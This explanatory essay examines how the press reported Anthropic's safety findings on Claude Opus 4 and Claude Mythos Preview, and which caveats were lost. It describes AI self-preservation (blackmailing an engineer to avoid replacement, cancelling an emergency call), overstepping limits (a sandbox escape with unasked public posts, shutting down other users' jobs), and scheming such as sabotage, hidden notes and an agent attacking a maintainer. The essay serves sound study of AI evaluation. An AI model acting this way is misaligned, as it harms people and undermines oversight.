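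Anthropic said that Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To produce blackmail, the researchers therefore designed the scenario so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Under these conditions, it often threatened to reveal the engineer's affair if the replacement went ahead.

Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of rollouts (complete runs of the scenario) when the emails stated that the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, but the card gives no figure for that version. The 84 per cent is a share of repeated runs of one constructed situation. It does not measure how often Opus 4 blackmails its users or resists attempts to switch it off.

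A few pages earlier, Anthropic described extreme actions of this kind as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. This is compatible with the 84 per cent figure. If such a situation came up in one conversation in a million, a model could attempt blackmail in 84 per cent of those cases and still do so less than once in a million conversations. But Anthropic gave no rate for ordinary use to support the word "rare". It was summarising how hard its researchers had to work to get the behaviour. That is useful evidence, but it is less exact than the 84 per cent figure, which readers are more likely to remember.

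### The headlines and the articles

Many headlines presented the test as a real event. The Decoder wrote in its headline that Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced", without indicating that the engineer was fictional, though the article describes simulated threats. The Ynetnews headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators to avoid being*, turned the fictional engineer into the model's real creators. Its article describes a test scenario at a fictional company, and Quartz's account also mentions the fictional company and the emails. Articles generally made clear that the scenario was staged, but readers had to open them to find out.

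The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, is in the present tense, as if it described how the system normally works. It mentions one condition of the test and omits the others. The article itself is among the most careful reports, and it quotes Anthropic's judgement that the behaviour was not "a major new risk". But the BBC slightly overstated that reassurance by first saying that the findings did not represent any fresh risks.

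*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) described the test again a month later, when Anthropic published a larger study. The three articles kept quite different details.

| Detail of the Opus 4 test | BBC | Axios | Nolan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented setting | Fictional company | Fictional emails | Fictional company |
| Instruction to consider long-term consequences | Included | Left out | Included |
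| Only two options left | Included | Left out | Included |
| Extreme actions rare and hard to elicit | Included | Left out | Left out |
| How often blackmail occurred | "often" | "on multiple occasions" | "in most of the test scenarios" |

The most important detail is that the model chose blackmail when its only other option was to accept its replacement. Readers who don't know its options were limited will assume that it preferred blackmail to everything else it could have done, which is nearly the opposite of what Anthropic found.

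None of these three articles printed the 84 per cent figure. PC Gamer put it in its headline without the conditions, then told readers that the statistic "requires context" and described the emails. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* was more exact. It gave the figure for the version of the test in which the replacement shared the model's values, and it mentioned the instruction about long-term consequences.

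Shortening a quotation can also remove a hedge. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, an outside testing group, to examine an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found the model trying to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Axios quoted this finding but left out the final clause, in which Apollo judged that the attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice". Apollo still advised against releasing that version, and Axios reported this advice and made clear that it concerned an early version. But without the final clause, readers could not tell that Apollo had found a strong tendency to scheme but much less ability to succeed at it.

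### The same test on other labs' models

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of sixteen models from several developers. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80. Anthropic had revised this scenario since the month before, so Opus 4's rise from 84 to 96 per cent does not mean that the model had become worse.

Anthropic's summary was that models from all developers had behaved this way "in at least some cases", when they had no other means of avoiding replacement or achieving their goals. *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be* (Harvey, 2025) changed models from all developers into all models, and "some cases" into a general rule, though "if need be" hints that the models had no alternative. Nolan's article for Fortune quoted Anthropic's admission that it had forced the models into "binary choices between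 failure and harm", but called DeepSeek-R1's 79 per cent the lowest rate. It was the lowest among the five models in Anthropic's first chart, but VentureBeat reported rates as low as 65 per cent.

VentureBeat also wrote that the systems had "deliberately chose[n]" harmful actions. Anthropic's researchers used similar language in their own report, writing that the models had "calculated" harmful behaviour to be "the optimal path".

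In a much more extreme scenario from the study, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". Willison, citing Anthropic's charts in *Agentic Misalignment*, wrote that Claude Opus 4 cancelled the call in 65 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22 per cent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

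This result was in the news again in February 2026, after a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, discussing the research at a conference the year before resurfaced on social media. NDTV called her remarks a "bombshell". When someone asked whether Claude had been ready to kill, McGregor said yes. Her answer was a fair summary of some runs by some versions of Claude, and a spoken reply can't include the charts. But NDTV's subheading, "AI Threatened To Blackmail, Kill Engineer", combined two separate tests as if they had the same victim. By then, Claude models that no longer attempted blackmail in Anthropic's test had been available for months.

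### What can a contrived test reveal?

Anthropic defends such tests by arguing that companies are giving AI agents more access to private information and more freedom to act. An agent that meets an obstacle in real work may run out of acceptable options, so a developer has reason to find out in advance what it would do next. Fortune (2025) made this argument in its coverage of the original test, which it openly described as "fictional and highly contrived". It concluded that the model was nevertheless capable of unethical strategic reasoning under those conditions.

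The similar results across developers support this reading, because they make it unlikely that a peculiarity of Claude's training explains the behaviour. Anthropic also found that Opus 4 attempted blackmail far more often in runs where it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious story. It is not decisive, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influence its behaviour, as Anthropic had acknowledged in the Opus 4 card.

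Anthropic's own study supplies the best argument on the other side. The researchers had placed the affair, the replacement and the engineer's role close together in a short set of emails. They warned that the model may have used the affair because the prompt made it so conspicuous, which they called a "Chekhov's gun" effect after the playwright's rule that a gun shown early in a play must later go off. Real inboxes contain thousands of irrelevant messages. As of June 2025, Anthropic knew of no case of this kind of misbehaviour in real use.

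Despite these limits, the test shows that the safety training of the time did not reliably prevent blackmail when a model had no acceptable way to reach its goal. It cannot show how often people will meet that situation. Readers will probably overestimate the danger to users if they see only "84 per cent", and may miss the fault in the training if they hear only that the test was artificial.

### When the reassuring news loses its hedges

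In May 2026 Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released the previous October, had scored perfectly on this evaluation, with no blackmail. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* said the problem "is now considered solved", and The Next Web (2026) wrote that Anthropic said it had "eliminated the behaviour from production models". Both outlets also reported the perfect scores behind these statements.

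Anthropic is less confident in its post, which calls the alignment of highly intelligent models "still an unsolved problem" and says the company's audits are "not yet sufficient to rule out" catastrophic actions that a model might take on its own initiative. Anthropic also explains that a perfect score on one test may mean little, because training a model on situations much like the test can cut its blackmail rate without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached a rate near zero partly in this way, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Anthropic then adopted training that looked less like the test and improved results on a broader assessment too, so the progress was real, but "solved" applies only to the test.

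In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures by running simulations with models from six developers. They found agents secretly altering research, helping a user to hide fraud, mislabelling data and coaching people to disclose confidential information. They introduced the results as "not real-world incidents" but "early warning signs". In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs. A headline announcing that Gemini sabotages research 55 per cent of the time would be arithmetically correct but would repeat the mistake made with the 84 per cent figure. Lynch and colleagues tried to prevent this by explaining, next to the figures, that they had deliberately searched for failures and had adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini. They added that twenty runs could show that a behaviour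 recurs but could not rank the models.

They also described a case from outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind. Nobody had set up a fictional company or closed off the agent's other options. One case cannot show how common such behaviour is. But Anthropic said in June 2025 that it knew of no real examples, and because of this case reporters can no longer repeat that statement as if it were current.

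## What did Anthropic say about Claude Mythos Preview, and what was reported?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2 from the public. Anthropic published a system card with many striking tests, as it had for Opus 4. According to many headlines, Anthropic said the model was "too dangerous" or "too powerful" to release, and some headlines linked the decision to an escape from a laboratory.

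Journalists already knew a little about Mythos because Anthropic had accidentally leaked a blog post about it two weeks earlier, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounted. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won’t Be Released* quoted the leaked description of Mythos as "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". This boast, which Anthropic had not yet meant to publish, was the first thing many people read about the model.

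### What Anthropic published on 7 April

The most prominent part of the announcement was Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a web page about the programme that gave partners access to the model. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

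In that warning, Anthropic predicted that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that this spread could have severe consequences. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* quoted the sentence accurately but placed it straight after a paragraph on Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos, where it reads as a prediction about Mythos alone.

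Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence the same day in a long technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Some of their language is just as dramatic. They call the model's arrival a "watershed moment for security" and write near the end that "the threat is not hypothetical". But they also qualify findings that Anthropic had stated without caveats on the Glasswing page.

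One of these is the claim about thousands of high-severity flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that they are "unable to state with certainty" that the flaws are that serious, because most of the severity ratings came from Mythos Preview itself. Professional reviewers had checked 198 reports by hand, and their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. But Anthropic was sending reviewers the bugs it considered most severe, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

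Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, and describing them in public would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published digital fingerprints of several unreleased reports so that people could later confirm that Anthropic had those documents in April.

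When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview known flaws in the Firefox browser, the model wrote working attacks 181 times, whereas Anthropic's previous best model had managed two in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote in the post, both models were attacking a test set-up that lacked some of the browser's usual layers of protection. Anthropic reported in the system card that almost every success in its version of this test relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had since fixed. The models faced the same conditions, so the comparison between them is sound, but the result does not mean that Mythos Preview could break into an ordinary, up-to-date copy of Firefox at that rate. Elsewhere in the post, the researchers do describe a browser attack that got through the protective layers.

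Anthropic's executives also gave interviews, and their spoken claims could be bolder than the company's written ones. Logan Graham leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Graham called the model "extremely autonomous" and said it could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". The written documents gave a figure of thousands, but that was how many the model had found so far. Graham's figure soon looked less extravagant, since Anthropic reported in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws.

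Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, though few reports repeated this. The common account that Anthropic cancelled a launch at the last moment was therefore wrong, or at least too simple.

Most of the remaining caveats were in the 244-page system card, which reporters had only hours to read and write about. Gizmodo's writer said, "I'm not going to pretend I've read the whole thing yet."

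### The risks in the system card

Anthropic wrote in the card's introduction that its decision not to release Mythos Preview to the public was "largely due to" the model's cybersecurity skills. In a footnote three pages later, it added that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". With Opus 4, by contrast, Anthropic's own rules required extra protections because it could not rule a danger out.

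For the dangers that the policy does cover, Anthropic concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". It gave a separate judgement on each:

- For known chemical and biological weapons, it considered the risk "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place.
- For new kinds of such weapons, it considered the risk low, "with substantial uncertainty".
- For the model acting against its developers' intentions, it considered the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models.
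- For AI that dramatically speeds up research, it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

Cyberattacks are not on this list. The phrases "could be severe" on the web page and "remain low" in the card refer to different dangers, so they do not contradict each other. Anthropic expected the risk from new weapons to stay low "even if we were to release the model for general availability", so biological weapons were not its reason for keeping the model back.

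The card itself has alarming passages, mostly about the future. Anthropic found it "alarming" that the world seemed to be heading quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. It also admitted that its assessments relied increasingly on subjective judgement, because the model did so well on many of its standard tests that they were no longer very informative.

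In the card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning that it came closest to behaving as its developers intended. But Anthropic also wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. It explained the apparent conflict by comparing two mountain guides. A skilled, careful guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. Similarly, people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely, and its rare mistakes can do more damage.

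Landymore quoted both statements in *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, an article for the news site Futurism, and called them "seemingly paradoxical". The article presents them as typical of the image Anthropic likes to project. It leaves out the explanation about the guides, so its readers would have had no way to tell that the statements were compatible.

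### The sandbox test

Many reports described the same incident from the card. During a behavioural test, Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos Preview access to a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment where software can run without affecting anything outside. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

The model gained broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a few services, and it emailed the researcher. It then posted details of what it had done, without being asked, on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public.

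Anthropic wrote that the escape showed "a potentially dangerous capability for circumventing our safeguards", and it called the public posts "concerning and unasked-for". The user had asked for the escape and the message. But Anthropic also counted the broad internet access among the model's "more concerning actions", so it is not completely clear how far the model went beyond its instructions before the posts.

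According to another footnote, the sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, or learned parameters. The model showed no ability to reach those weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems, so the incident "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment". In a harder test reported elsewhere in the card, an early version found no new way to break out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

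The detail most likely to change a reader's view was that the model had been told to escape, and some outlets included it. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* opened with the sandwich anecdote, but soon explained that researchers had asked the model to break out to test the container's security. Gizmodo wrote that the model had been "challenged to 'escape'". The newsletter NextDraft, in *Modern Mythos*, quoted an article saying the model had "broken out of the company's internal sandbox", with no mention of the request.

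Other reports described the model as rebelling when it had followed an instruction. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Powerful AI Model Broke Out Of Its Digital Cage* reported that the model "defied security parameters" and then bragged to the researcher about it. The user had asked for both the escape and the email, although the public posts could fairly count as bragging. A post on the Chinese web portal NetEase described the escape and the email and then stated, "No one told it to do this," which is the opposite of what Anthropic wrote.

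### How the escape became a reason

The headline of ForkLog's *Anthropic Restricts Public Access to AI Model Mythos After “Laboratory Escape”* presents the incident as the event that led to the restriction, but the article itself attributes the decision to "significant security risks" and mentions that escaping was the goal of the test. Business Insider's *Anthropic says its latest AI model is too powerful for public release* (Griffiths, 2026) does not state a causal link, but the full headline continues "and that it broke containment during testing", which encourages readers to infer one. "Broke containment" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's footnote unless the reader knows that it refers only to the sandbox.

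Landymore's article mentions that the model was instructed to escape and that Anthropic had been testing an earlier version. But it also says that the model's reckless behaviour gives "a partial idea" of why Anthropic was hesitant to release it. It quotes the footnote about the sandwich but leaves out the one directly above it, about containment.

Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) connects the misbehaviour to the limited release more subtly. It lists four examples of misbehaviour, then quotes Graham saying that "these capabilities are so strong" that security needs a new approach, and adds that "that's why" only a few chosen partners are getting the model. Graham presumably meant hacking skill, but a reader who had just finished the list could easily think "that's why" referred to the misbehaviour.

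There is good evidence that the escape was not the main reason for the limited release. All the severe incidents in the card involved earlier versions, and Anthropic thought the final model was greatly improved. It also judged that the model's benefits justified "the seemingly-manageable risks that its behavior can pose". *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) said that the model's ability to build attacks had been one of Anthropic's "primary motivations" for limiting the release.

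The mistake is understandable. "Largely" leaves room for other reasons, and breaking out of a sandbox takes some of the same skills as breaking into a network. The card's abstract gives only a "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for the decision, so a reporter who read only the abstract would have had to guess which capabilities it meant.

Anthropic was mainly worried that people would use the model to attack computers, and it proposed fixing as many software flaws as possible before similar models became common. Readers who think Anthropic restricted the model because it was out of control will worry about a different problem and see little point in a programme for repairing software.

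The focus on the escape also drew attention away from worse news. Anthropic had let its staff use an early version widely from 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review. In the card, Anthropic admits that the review missed the most concerning behaviour and that the company had been unaware of how much risk these early versions posed. It counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and the model shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Anthropic ultimately considered the risk manageable, but the incidents happened during real work, without anyone telling the model to misbehave. Gizmodo, ForkLog, Landymore and both Axios articles left out the admission about the review.

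### Other claims that changed

The card reports a score of 0.83 on CyberGym, a test in which a model receives a general description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce it. Axios wrote that the model "successfully reproduced vulnerabilities" and created attacks for them on the first attempt in 83.1 per cent of cases. Axios didn't mention that the model was given descriptions, though "reproduced" suggests that the flaws were already known. Two weeks later, an article in Fortune (2026) gave the model "an 83 percent success rate in exploit creation", which made the figure sound like the model's chance of breaking into any target.

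Carlini and colleagues wrote that the oldest flaw they had found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, ended its quotation just before the word "bug" and so described the operating system, instead of the bug, as 27 years old and "now patched".

The next table includes two more sources. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) is from Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, and *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) is a short newsletter item from Semafor. The last column uses the five parts of a careful statement.

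| What Anthropic wrote | Reported version | Part lost |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, such abilities "could make cyberattacks of all kinds much more frequent and destructive" | Constellation Research: wide release "would likely result in a cybersecurity nightmare" | Confidence: "could" became "would likely" |
| The skills came from general improvements, and "we did not explicitly train" the model to have them | Council on Foreign Relations: the model had "independently developed" an attack capability | Finding: a side effect of training became the model's own project |
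| Most flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic was reporting them privately | Semafor: Mythos "exposed" flaws "for which no fix exists" | Conditions: the private reporting, which gives developers time to write fixes |
| A simulated user told an earlier version to escape and send a message | Axios: "Hack + brag" | Conditions and scope: the instruction and the earlier version |
| Earlier versions acted aggressively in a business simulation when told to pursue only one goal | Axios: Mythos acted "like a cutthroat executive" | Conditions and scope: the instruction and the earlier version |
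| The restriction was "largely due to" cybersecurity skills | ForkLog headline: access restricted after a "Laboratory Escape" | Reason |
| No general release of this model, but an "eventual goal" of offering similar ones widely | Gizmodo headline: "So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released" | Scope and reason: which model, for whom, and why |

Some of these losses are small. Gizmodo later names several of the partners, and Semafor immediately explains that Anthropic had shared the model with companies to strengthen their defences. Constellation Research's change is more serious because readers can't tell how much doubt the original expressed.

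Accurate reporting did not take more space. Quartz (2026) said in one sentence that the model was unreleased and that "the company says" it can find and exploit flaws better than nearly all human experts. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, used the phrase "limited-release-only" in its headline, which is shorter than "too dangerous to release" and describes what Anthropic did.

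### Was the model "too dangerous to release"?

Most outlets reported that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous or too powerful to release publicly. Scientific American wrote that "the company says Mythos is too dangerous to release publicly", and the description of the BBC podcast The Global Story's *Mythos* (2026) episode has nearly the same wording. Others used "powerful" instead. An NBC News clip cited in Small Wars Journal's *Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) was titled "Anthropic says newest AI model is too powerful to release to public", and KQED's *Anthropic’s New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026) also attributes this claim to Anthropic. Anthropic used neither phrase on the Glasswing page or in the card's account of its decision.

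There is a good case that this paraphrase is fair, even though it doesn't use the original words. Anthropic chose not to offer the model to the public, mainly because of the harm that attackers might do with it. It wrote that it would first need safeguards to block the model's "most dangerous outputs", and that its next Opus model would not pose "the same level of risk". The phrase also fits Mythos better than it fitted GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI had mostly imagined how people might misuse its model and said it was unsure of its decision, whereas Anthropic had found real flaws in software that millions of people use and expressed no such doubt. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported significant improvement on simulated attacks.

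But "too dangerous to release" leaves out that Anthropic had released the model in a restricted form, to about 50 organisations. It also leaves out that the danger depended on the lack of safeguards and on how many flaws remained unfixed, both of which could change. The phrase makes the danger sound permanent, which is why The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) could treat a version with guardrails as a notable turn only two months later. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, which carries the headline of a long feature article, goes further. It presents Anthropic's judgement as a fact that the company had discovered, because people can only "learn" something that is true.

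The phrase also leaves out a disagreement about which choice was safer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported that some security experts and developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use, thought the world would be safer if every defender had the model. They thought withholding it was dangerous too, because organisations outside Anthropic's chosen group would have to defend themselves without it. Anthropic answered that attackers might gain more than defenders in the short term. Neither side could prove its case in April, since nobody had seen what a general release would do.

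"Too powerful to release" is a worse paraphrase. It is close to the abstract's "large increase in capabilities", but it leaves out what could go wrong and sounds as much like praise as a warning.

Whether "too dangerous" misleads readers depends largely on what follows it. Nolan begins by reporting that Anthropic considers the model "too dangerous to release" because it is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the next sentence, Nolan explains that a small group of companies would have access, to give defenders time. Those two sentences are enough to give readers a reasonably accurate idea of the decision, but "too dangerous to release" alone probably isn't.

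### The first official reactions

In the week of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of banks to an urgent meeting to warn them about the cybersecurity risks associated with Mythos, according to a report quoted by NextDraft. The following week, Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive at the White House. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed that meeting partly to discussion of Mythos and partly to recent cyberattacks.

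Officials had sources other than the headlines, so the timing of the bank meeting doesn't show that the headlines prompted it. Axios reported that Anthropic had been briefing the Commerce Department, the government's cybersecurity agency and "a broader array of actors". According to Nolan, the company had been warning officials for at least a month. Neither account mentions the Treasury by name, so Bessent may have been responding to a briefing, to the news or to both.

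The meeting is also weak evidence of how dangerous Mythos was. Graham expected other companies to have similar models within six to 18 months. If he was even roughly right, it made sense to tell banks early, whether or not anyone expected an attack soon. In June, The Straits Times wrote that Anthropic's warning had "caused panic among executives and government officials", which is a much stronger reaction than holding a meeting, even an urgent one.

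Other institutions reacted within about ten days. Scientific American reported that German banks were consulting the authorities and cybersecurity experts, and that the Bank of England said it had intensified its testing of AI risks. It also quoted Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thought defenders should take Mythos seriously but expected much less harm than in the worst-case scenarios. He said security chiefs and the companies that sell them products have good reason to emphasise the most severe outcomes. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the model "a big deal" but said it was "unlikely to prove to be the end of the world".

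The British MP Danny Kruger wrote to the government about Mythos. *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*, an article on a little-known news site, says that the letter warned of "catastrophic cybersecurity risks". It is unclear whether Kruger or the site chose the word "catastrophic". It is stronger than Anthropic's word, "severe", and the phrase leaves out Anthropic's "could".

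## When is a lab's caution dismissed as hype, and has the dismissal held up?

While officials were meeting about Mythos, other people were calling the announcement an advertisement. Such dismissals are usually hard to check, because outsiders can't learn what a model can do if the lab keeps it to itself. Mythos Preview is an exception because outsiders tested it within weeks, Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class with safeguards in June, and by November there were seven months of records on the flaws Mythos Preview had found.

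### The argument that warnings are advertising

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also implies that the product is powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggested that such stories spread "perhaps because this is the best advertising money can't buy". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute called the Mythos announcement an example of "fear, uncertainty, and doubt", a phrase the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s to denounce aggressive marketing. People who agree on little else make this accusation. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* noted that many of the industry's fiercest critics would side with David Sacks, a Trump adviser, in calling Anthropic's warnings self-serving.

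Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made the most specific complaints. Khlaaf told The Guardian that Mythos was "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", and that the restricted release kept independent experts from checking Anthropic's claims. The article was headlined *'Too powerful for the public': inside Anthropic's bid to win the AI publicity war*. In The Observer, Khlaaf also pointed out that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that aren't real).

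Together, these complaints make a strong argument. A restricted release brings the publicity of a breakthrough, limits outside checking and gets the product to large customers. It may also save money. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as one of its Opus models. A company short of computing capacity would have a reason to ration such a model even if the model were harmless. Anthropic could therefore have made the same decision for purely commercial reasons.

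In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes the complaint a moral one. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". He argues that if labs believe their warnings, they must stop building the technology and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for money.

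Newport is right that a lab can use its rivals as an excuse indefinitely. But the argument doesn't account for a lab that does not know whether its product is dangerous. Such a lab can restrict the product while it finds out, which is neither stopping nor pretending. Another objection, from a reader replying to Newport, is that fossil fuel companies knew their products carried grave risks and hid them. If AI labs behaved "like normal consumer product companies", as Newport asks, the public might hear less about real dangers.

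Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has rejected the idea that warnings are the main reason people dislike AI. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies and governments. That may be true, but it does not address the charge that the warnings help Anthropic sell its models.

### Four claims that people run together

"It's just hype" can be any of several claims, and each needs different evidence. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises AI companies, made some of these claims about Mythos, as did Khlaaf and Newport.

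| Claim | Who made it about Mythos | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab profits from the warning | Khlaaf, Schneier | Sales, prices and press coverage |
| The evidence is thin | Khlaaf, Schneier | How much outsiders can check |
| The ability is not new | Newport, Marcus | What earlier or cheaper models can do |
| The risk is small | Marcus, who saw no "immediate threat" | Attacks on defended systems, and harm outside the laboratory |

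We can infer little about the size of the risk from the fact that Anthropic profits from the warning. Suppose that before the announcement someone thinks the model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous. If Anthropic would have issued the same warning about a harmless model, the warning isn't evidence either way, and their estimate should stay at one in ten. They would need evidence that the model is harmless to lower it to one in a hundred. The warning would be such evidence only if labs warned more readily about harmless models than about dangerous ones, and none of these critics argues that.

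In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport recommends almost entirely discounting the labs' claims until outsiders can verify them. This is reasonable advice about how much to believe Anthropic, but it doesn't establish how much danger there is.

### Was the evidence thin?

Anthropic's caution about Mythos was dismissed as hype in April. Flaws that researchers make public usually get an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such flaws, found it odd that Anthropic claimed thousands of serious flaws but named only one CVE found by Mythos. Khlaaf's complaints about false positives and comparisons were also accurate.

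On 22 May, Anthropic published some of the missing information. It reported that independent security firms, and in a few cases its own staff, had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated as high or critical in severity. Of these, 90.6 per cent were real, a false-positive rate of 9.4 per cent, but only 62.4 per cent were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported much closer agreement in April, so the small sample it used then seems to have made the model look more accurate than it was.

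Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws probably still holds after these corrections. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and nearly 3,900 of them would be if the confirmed rate held for all of them. But most of that figure is extrapolated from the flaws people had checked. The largest totals need even more care because they count "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced "before any triage", that is, before anyone had sorted the real ones from the mistakes.

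Khlaaf's request for a comparison with existing tools has been only partly met. The best comparison comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already searched it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) quotes curl's lead maintainer, who saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left to find.

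### Was the ability new?

Newport was right that AI models had been finding and attacking software flaws for some time. Anthropic's own researchers had described this a month before the Mythos announcement, in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that Claude had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, classed 14 of those 22 as high-severity.

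This is a good answer to the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote as if the ability had arrived suddenly and imagined every criminal and terrorist group having it. It is a weaker answer to Anthropic, which had written of a "leap" in skills that had been growing over the past year, so the dispute with Anthropic is about the size of the leap.

Newport thought Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 was modest. On the CyberGym test, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6. Epoch AI uses a later score of 74 per cent for Opus 4.6, which narrows the gap. But Epoch AI also considers the test almost saturated, meaning that strong models already score near the achievable maximum, so the test can no longer separate them well.

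Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security tests into an index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Most of the tests measure exploit development, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack, and Epoch AI concludes that the advance in this skill was clear.

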